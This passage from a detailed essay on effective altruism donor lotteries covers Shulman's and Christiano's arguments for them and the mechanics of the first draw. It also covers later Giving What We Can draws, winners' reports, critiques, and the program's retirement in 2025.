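Funging can also happen when the small donor doesn't want it. Open Philanthropy had considered covering a fixed share of a charity's funding gap each year, so that small donations would add to the charity's total funding. In *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), Shulman pointed out that this may not work if the unfilled part of the gap carries over. Suppose the foundation covers half the gap each year and everything left unfilled carries over. An extra $1 from a small donor makes next year's gap $1 smaller, so the foundation gives 50 cents less that year, 25 cents less the year after and so on,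 until it has saved the whole dollar.

The value of adding money to a giant foundation's budget depends on what the foundation does with its last dollar. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in 2016 and was saving nearly all of it, so an extra dollar might go unspent for many years. Research would probably identify better grants by then, but the foundation would also have used up many of the best opportunities. With logarithmic returns, expanding a field 10 to 100 times cuts the value of the next dollar there by 90% to 99%. If research made each dollar five times as effective while the field grew tenfold, the last dollar would still do only half as much good as an early one.

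Even so, Shulman thought Open Philanthropy's last dollar would probably do more good than a donation to GiveWell's top charities. That is a high standard for a small donor, but he believed donors with between $100,000 and $100 million could sometimes exceed it.

One advantage is that a lottery winner can spend more time per dollar than a large foundation can. Open Philanthropy's published grants came to well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked, while a winner who spends 200 hours on $100,000 allocates only $500 an hour. Shulman asked why a foundation wouldn't just hire the people who do such research, or use their results. He answered that managers have limited time to hire and supervise staff, and that some good researchers may want to live in another city or work in a different culture.

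A smaller donor also has less to lose from controversy. Shulman imagined a foundation that is seeking religious leaders' help with a policy. Funding critical studies of religious texts could ruin that effort, so the foundation may decide against it, but a donor with no such relationships can fund the studies.

Charities benefit from having several funders too. A research group that depends on one foundation may hesitate to publish results the foundation dislikes, and it could collapse if the foundation stops funding it. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Open Philanthropy conceded in October 2025 that it provided a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy.

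AI safety was also Shulman's main evidence that smaller donors had found good opportunities first. For several years before Open Philanthropy entered either area, he had advised people to fund new effective altruist organizations and work on risks from AI. One such funder was the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund that Nick Beckstead and an anonymous donor had run since 2012. It gave early support to the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, among others. Open Philanthropy found AI risk controversial and hard to evaluate, but later made it a major focus. Beckstead said that its arrival made it harder to find opportunities as promising and neglected as before.

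Shulman cautioned that Open Philanthropy's later interest does not prove that the early donors achieved more per dollar than it will with its last dollar, which it will spend with far more information. He thought it plausible that their donations as a whole did. However, he had advised the EA Giving Group, so he was partly assessing his own recommendations. The group also combined a rich donor with a specialist, so its record is weak evidence of what a randomly selected winner would do with $100,000.

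Shulman advised small donors to enter lotteries in stages. Someone with $1,000 could first try for $100,000 and, if they won, study whether a 10% chance of $1 million would be better. He suggested that most small donors aim for $50,000 to $500,000. A good project may need only a few hundred thousand dollars, and a winner who gambles again will probably lose the money that could have funded it.

### Who else is in the lottery

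Shulman calculated that a lottery moves no money, on average, from one person's causes to another's. He was responding to many people's worry that a lottery will send their money to causes they dislike. If ten people each put in $10,000, an entrant has a 90% chance of losing $10,000 to someone else's choice and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money. The expected loss and the expected gain are both $9,000.

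With a backstop, the other entrants matter even less. If the block is fixed at $100,000, Alice's 1% chance comes out of Christiano's unsold tickets and leaves everyone else's odds unchanged.

Shulman made an exception for entrants whose causes are harmful and do more harm per dollar with larger sums. In a thought experiment that helps show when this matters, a donor and the devil each stake $10,000 on a coin toss. The devil already has trillions of dollars, so the result doesn't change how much evil he does, and a donor with increasing returns should accept the bet. But a poorer opponent can be more dangerous. If a group has $10,000 and needs $20,000 to start a harmful campaign, it gains a 50% chance of starting one.

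Hoffman suggested that donors enter only if they would find the same odds attractive from a casino. Under that test, entrants don't count the good that other winners do, since those people would have given to charity anyway.

A random winner may still be a poor judge of charities. *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, a 2025 critique, recommends pooled funds with expert managers instead. Its author argued in the comments that a winner might need about 500 hours to find better grants than such a fund, which is a lot of work to allocate $100,000 to $200,000. At $50 an hour, that time would cost $25,000, and to make up for that, the winner would have to make a $150,000 grant about 17% more effective than the fund would.

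One reply was that the winner can always give the money to the fund, so the lottery offers the same result with an option to do better. This is right if winners know their limits. But a comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* pointed out that a winner may feel that giving to a fund wastes the win, or worry that it looks like admitting poor judgment. A winner who gives in to that pressure could do less good than a donor who gave directly to the fund.

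The same commenter accepted the argument for individual entrants but doubted that lotteries improve giving as a whole, because the winner thinks harder about where to give while everyone else has less reason to think about it.

### Reasons to keep some money out

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had a similar concern in 2016. Shulman's December essay had persuaded him that a lottery was probably a good idea for many small donors, but he gave three reasons against putting in everything. One was that people take the choice of charity more seriously when they still have a meaningful sum to give. Shulman agreed, and had already suggested setting some money aside for practice.

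Cotton-Barratt also noted that a donor may want to promise a young charity money for next year so that it can expand now. Someone who will probably lose next year's lottery can't make that promise. Shulman accepted this for charities with few potential donors. But he thought fast-growing startups were a limited part of the charitable world, and that better-informed donors could often support them over several years.

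Finally, people who work in a field may notice small, urgent needs and meet them without taking up a large funder's time. Shulman agreed, as long as the needs were smaller than the donor's savings. For larger ones, he recommended sharing a fund with others in the same position. He added that a DAF can't pay for opportunities that aren't tax-deductible, such as political contributions.

Shulman largely conceded these points. They leave a good case for putting part of a donation budget into a lottery, but a weaker one for putting in all of it, especially for people with inside knowledge of a field.

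### Large and correlated fortunes

Risk neutrality is easier to defend for someone with $1,000 than for a millionaire. Tomasik (2013) guessed that $1 billion would let him do only 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because he would struggle to find enough excellent charities and would have to leave many choices to staff with slightly different aims. If he is right, trading $1 million for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion would lose 50% to 70% of the expected good.

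Donors whose wealth depends on the same company can have this problem even if each has much less. Effective altruists discussed it in 2026 because the founders and employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, have pledged a large part of their shares to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that a company fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching donations were together worth about $156 billion when trading in the shares began on November 19. Four days later the figure was $144 billion. This total excludes the founders' own pledges, which are not legally binding.

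Keeping such shares affects charities differently from buying a lottery ticket, although the two may look similar. Suppose 1,000 donors each have $1 million. If each tosses a separate coin for double or nothing, their causes still get about $1 billion in total. If they all hold the same stock, which will either double or become worthless, the causes get $2 billion or nothing. Each donation is small relative to the cause, but the combined donations are not, so diminishing returns make the shared bet worse than the separate ones.

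The timing of a loss also matters. Tomasik, drawing on an argument by Christiano, noted that donations fall when stock markets do, so a dollar does more good after a crash. The 2026 forum post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raised the concern that AI shares might collapse if advanced AI goes badly, which may be when donations are needed most. One counterargument is that AI shares would more likely fall because AI had turned out to be less powerful than expected, which would make safety work less urgent. The post rejected this on technical grounds. The problem is simpler for malaria charities, because a fall in AI shares would reduce donations without reducing the need for nets.

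A sudden increase in funding also affects how long a lottery winner should wait before donating. Transformer reported that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, expected his own donations to do more good if he made them before the Anthropic money arrived. Suppose a field's funding doubles while a winner spends a year studying it. With logarithmic returns, each dollar then does half as much good, and if the winner's research makes the donation 30% more effective, each dollar still does only 65% as much good as it would have a year earlier.

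## The lotteries that were held and what they showed

The first lottery's winner took more than three years to give all the money away, although the sum was smaller than planned. Paul Christiano had offered a block of $100,000, but the 18 entrants contributed only $45,650, so he cut the block to that amount before the draw, as he explained in *Donor lottery details* (Christiano, 2017). This guaranteed that one of the entrants would win and removed his own risk, so he also dropped his 1% fee. The winner could still ask him for a double-or-nothing bet to get up to $100,000.

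### The first draw

Christiano needed a random number that neither he nor the entrants could influence. He used the randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a new random value every minute. The draw worked as follows:

1. Christiano took the whole numbers from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775. These are all the values that ten hexadecimal (base 16) digits can express.
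2. He divided them among the entrants in proportion to their contributions. Timothy Telleen-Lawton had paid $5,050, which was 11% of the total, and got the numbers from 0 to about 121.6 billion. Gregory Lewis had paid $5,000 and got the next 120.4 billion. The smallest contribution, $100, bought a 0.2% chance.
3. He emailed the terms to the entrants and published a hash of them, a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text would produce a different code, so he couldn't secretly rewrite the terms after seeing the result.
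4. At noon Pacific time on January 15, 2017, the beacon's first ten digits were 0CF7565C0F, or 55,689,239,567 in ordinary decimal notation. That number was in Telleen-Lawton's range, so he won.

These steps made the draw hard to rig, but the entrants still had to trust Christiano to pay. Many of them knew him or each other. One reader of the announcement knew none of them and decided not to enter, because checking their reputations would have taken too long.

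Christiano spent three or four hours organizing the lottery. The main nuisance was his fund's $5,000 minimum contribution. He recommended that future lotteries use swaps, in which an entrant gives $500 to a charity the host already supports, and the host gives that charity $500 less and puts the money into the lottery.

### What the first winner funded

Telleen-Lawton gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in 2017. He had met its leaders that October at two workshops near Prague. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran the workshops and had hired him as an instructor. The Czech group found the venue and arranged food, lodging and transport for about 40 people at each workshop. At least one instructor thought it did this better than CFAR usually did in California. But the group's director, who had worked almost full-time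 for very little pay, had just left for a paid job. The grant paid for one full-time employee.

Telleen-Lawton (2020), in *Donor Lottery Debrief*, estimated that the association would otherwise have taken at least eight more months to hire anyone. He believed the earlier start helped it win money from other funders and expand its projects, including a summer school on AI safety. The estimate came from conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the association's leaders, so it isn't independent evidence.

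The other $23,500 went in spring 2020 to Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that combined epidemic models with forecasters' judgments to help governments respond to COVID-19. Telleen-Lawton thought it was an excellent gamble, though it would probably achieve nothing. The project had to decide quickly how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and large funders might have taken much longer to commit. By August, a Vox article had cited its research, and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials. This is modest evidence of success, and Telleen-Lawton did not claim that the project had yet changed the course of the pandemic anywhere.

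Both grants fit Shulman's prediction that a medium-sized donor could pay for a new position or act before a foundation did. Telleen-Lawton said that if he had been donating just his original $5,000, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew.

The larger sum also delayed his giving. He no longer wanted to support well-known charities that seemed to be getting enough from Open Philanthropy, and he had trouble finding others. If a donation loses 5% of its value each year, a three-year delay reduces a 30% gain from research to about 11%. The money grew by almost $3,000 while he held it, but he thought an ordinary stock index fund would have added at least $5,000 more.

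He thought his biggest mistake was not telling more people that he was looking for projects. Neither recipient knew he had money to give until he or a friend found them. He also thought that living in the San Francisco Bay Area, among many other effective altruists, had made it much easier to hear about unfunded projects. If so, a winner who lives elsewhere may achieve less with the same sum.

### Blocks and backstops

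Christiano and Shulman asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement, to run the next lottery. Deere (2017) announced a block of $100,000, again with Christiano as the backstop. If entrants contribute more than that, the organizers open another block. For example, if entrants contribute $150,000, the first block is full, so an entrant is certain to win it, and the second is half full. If an entrant wins the second block, the backstop adds $50,000 to complete it. If not, the backstop decides where the entrants' $50,000 goes.

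One reader asked why the organizers didn't put everything into a single pot with no upper limit. The answer was that a surge of interest after people had entered could make the pot too large to spend well. A winner who wants more than $100,000 can gamble again, but nobody can shrink a pot after winning it. Larger pots are also riskier for the backstop. The cost of that risk rises with the square of the amount at stake, so doubling the pot at the same odds roughly quadruples it.

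Shulman later provided the backstop. Deere (2019), in *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*, said the money would come from Shulman's discretionary funds at CEA. These probably came from a $5 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in March 2018 to set up a fund for him to administer. Shulman's funds also backed the January 2022 draws, "as in previous years", according to Deere (2021), in *The 2021 EA Funds Donor Lottery is now open*. When the backstop wins a block, the organizers report "no winner". In 2019 they were keeping money won this way to help pay for later lotteries.

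Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, took over the donor lottery at the end of 2021. Its *Donor Lottery* lists 16 draws after Christiano's.

| Draw | Blocks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave |
| January 2019 | $100,000; $500,000 | No winner; Ross Rheingans-Yoo |
| January 2020 | $100,000; $500,000 | Echo Nolan; Elizabeth Barnes |
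| January 2021 | $20,000; $100,000; $500,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois won the $500,000 |
| January 2022 | $100,000; $500,000; $2 million | No winner; Lorenzo Buonanno; anonymous |
| January 2023 | $100,000; $500,000; $2 million | No winner of any block |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | Drawn |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | Anonymous |

No entrant won anything in January 2023, according to the results Giving What We Can posted under Kuhn and Baka (2022), *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*. The EA Forum's wiki entry on donor lotteries once wrongly reported that two donors had won the right to allocate $2 million that month. An earlier version of the entry had correctly reported that two donors won a total of $2.5 million in January 2022. An editor seems to have updated the date and the amount but kept the two winners.

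The backstop was likely to win in 2023 because it held 74% of the tickets for the $100,000 block and 96.6% for the $2 million block, so entrants had paid only about $26,000 and $68,000. The backstop withdrew later that year. Giving What We Can did not name it but said its reasons for withdrawing had nothing to do with the lottery itself. The next draw offered a single block of $100,000.

When so many tickets are unsold, a winner mostly directs the backstop's money. A forum user named Jason argued in 2022 that entrants should therefore ask whether they would spend it better than the backstop, who had probably thought hard about where to give. Buonanno, who had won $500,000 that January, replied that the backstop loses nothing on average. In the $2 million block, for example, the entrants' $68,000 bought a 3.4% chance of directing $2 million, which is worth $68,000 in expectation. In return,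 the backstop had a 96.6% chance of directing the entrants' $68,000 along with its own money.

The lottery's benefit therefore depends on whether a winner would use each dollar better than the entrants would have used their original donations. The quality of the backstop's choices doesn't affect this, as long as the backstop is rich enough to be risk-neutral. But a rare win could still let a careless donor, rather than a careful one, decide where almost $2 million goes. Buonanno pointed out that a winner worried about this can ask the backstop to choose.

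### Two winners' reports

Adam Gleave published *2017 donor lottery report* (2018) a little over nine months after winning $100,000. He wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the organizations he had chosen still needed money. One was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. He also set out measures for later judging how well his grants had worked.

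Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won $500,000 in January 2019. Almost two years later, in Rheingans-Yoo (2020), *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, he explained how he had allocated the first $165,000. He gave $120,000 to the European affiliate and $45,000 to the Asia-Pacific affiliate of the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for meat and other animal products. He used the second round of grants for neglected responses to COVID-19 and had barely started on the third.

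Rheingans-Yoo had expected to fund work on the far future or on building the effective altruism movement. He found that far-future work already had many large donors who knew the field better than he did. Movement building was hard to judge from Hong Kong because it depended so much on knowing the people involved. He considered leaving the decision to expert-run funds in these areas, but found their recent grants just as hard to evaluate. His experience suggests that choosing a fund can be difficult too, even though, as the lottery's defenders say, a winner who doubts his own judgment can always give to one.

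Gleave assessed ALLFED, a young organization, from scratch. Rheingans-Yoo instead looked for something that other donors had missed about an established one. Suppose a charity's effectiveness depends on ten features, and other donors have studied five and guessed the rest. A newcomer who finds that one of the guesses was too low can conclude that the charity deserves more money, even without checking the other nine. Rheingans-Yoo thought this approach works only if most money, perhaps 80%, still comes from donors who examine the whole charity.

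He believed that animal welfare donors overestimate how many people they can persuade to care about animal suffering. The Good Food Institute doesn't depend on such persuasion, since it wants meat substitutes to win on price and taste, so he thought those donors underrated it. He may be right, though Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities in this field, had named it a top charity five times in a row. The two grants were about 1% of the institute's projected fundraising for 2020, and Rheingans-Yoo expected it to respond by moving some of its other money elsewhere. He thought this was fine, because its managers might know better uses for the money.

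His position in Hong Kong helped him question the Asia-Pacific team about its plans in detail, which small donors can rarely do, but he judged that his work fell short of Gleave's. Neither his report nor Telleen-Lawton's debrief gives the number of hours spent, although a reader had asked Telleen-Lawton for it, so it is impossible to say whether the extra research justified the time.

Winners never had to publish anything. Deere at first planned to encourage reports strongly, but softened this after a reader said that feeling accountable would make entering less attractive. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* raised the same concern after Gleave's report. It was written by someone who was entering a lottery and did not relish having to write a report. Keeping reports optional probably attracted more entrants, but it also means that the public record comes from the winners who were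 most willing to explain themselves.

### Doubts about the record

Jeff Kaufman accepted the theory behind lotteries but argued in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, written in November 2022, that they were probably slightly harmful on balance. His main concern was that if you enter a lottery and a friend asks where you gave this year, you have to explain a strange scheme, and the friend may conclude that you gambled away your donation. The friend also gets no help in choosing a charity. A small donor who researches charities and publishes the results can influence other people's giving without winning a lottery.

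Readers had raised the same problem in 2017. One reply was that such a bold scheme would attract analytical people. A more useful reply was that Jacob Steinhardt, an entrant in the first lottery, had put most of his donations into it and given the rest directly, for practice and to show others where he gave. Doing this answers much of Kaufman's objection, but it takes some of the time that a lottery is meant to save.

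Kaufman also noted that he had once donated enough each year to be in much the same position as a lottery winner, but he had done little extra research, and that research had never changed his mind. Telleen-Lawton's experience was the opposite. The two cases suggest that the benefit varies greatly between winners, which matters when the winner is random.

The anonymous critique *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort*, published in February 2025, was harsher. It argued that demand for lotteries was low and that winners rarely published their work. It identified no full report after the one from the 2018–19 lottery, though Buonanno had posted some thoughts in a comment after his 2022 win. It also found no evidence that winners were leaving their decisions to expert funds, but said this might only be because nobody knew where recent winners had given.

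The figures support the point about demand. The January 2025 lottery had 21 donors, only three more than Christiano's first lottery eight years earlier. According to Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024), *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, they gave $108,577.65, so the backstop still held almost half the tickets. One reply to the critique was that low demand matters little, because a lottery is cheap to run and takes almost no attention from people who don't enter. Another was that a winner's extra research improves the use of the money even if nobody publishes it.

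The AI researcher Neel Nanda defended lotteries mainly as a way to save time, because donors who lose can skip the research. That is sound, but the savings may be small. If the 17 losing entrants in 2017 would each have spent two hours choosing a charity, as Telleen-Lawton said he would have, the lottery saved them 34 hours. His own search may well have taken longer, in which case the first lottery was worthwhile only if he made better grants.

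Nobody has measured whether winners' grants do more good than the donations they replaced. To find out, organizers would have to ask entrants before the draw where they would otherwise give, then compare those charities with the winner's choices. Even then, the comparison would be hard because the winners funded things as different as meat substitutes and epidemic forecasts. Telleen-Lawton's debrief is encouraging, but it is one winner's assessment of his own decisions.

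### The end of the Giving What We Can lottery

In April 2025 Giving What We Can announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it would stop running the lottery. It had decided to focus on its pledge, with a long-term goal of one million people giving $3 billion a year, and thought someone else would be better placed to run lotteries. It said that closing a project did not necessarily mean the project lacked value. By its count, the 16 lotteries since 2018 had produced $4.7 million in winnings. This roughly matches the table, where the blocks won by entrants add up to $4.62 million. Including the five blocks that no entrant won, the total is $7.42 million.

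Giving What We Can offered its software and advice to any successor and held early talks with CEA and EA Funds, which had run the lottery before. It also promised to keep helping past winners who still had money to allocate. When a reader asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year, Buonanno answered that Giving What We Can would not run one, but guessed that people could organize their own if enough were interested. The last known draw was in January 2025.
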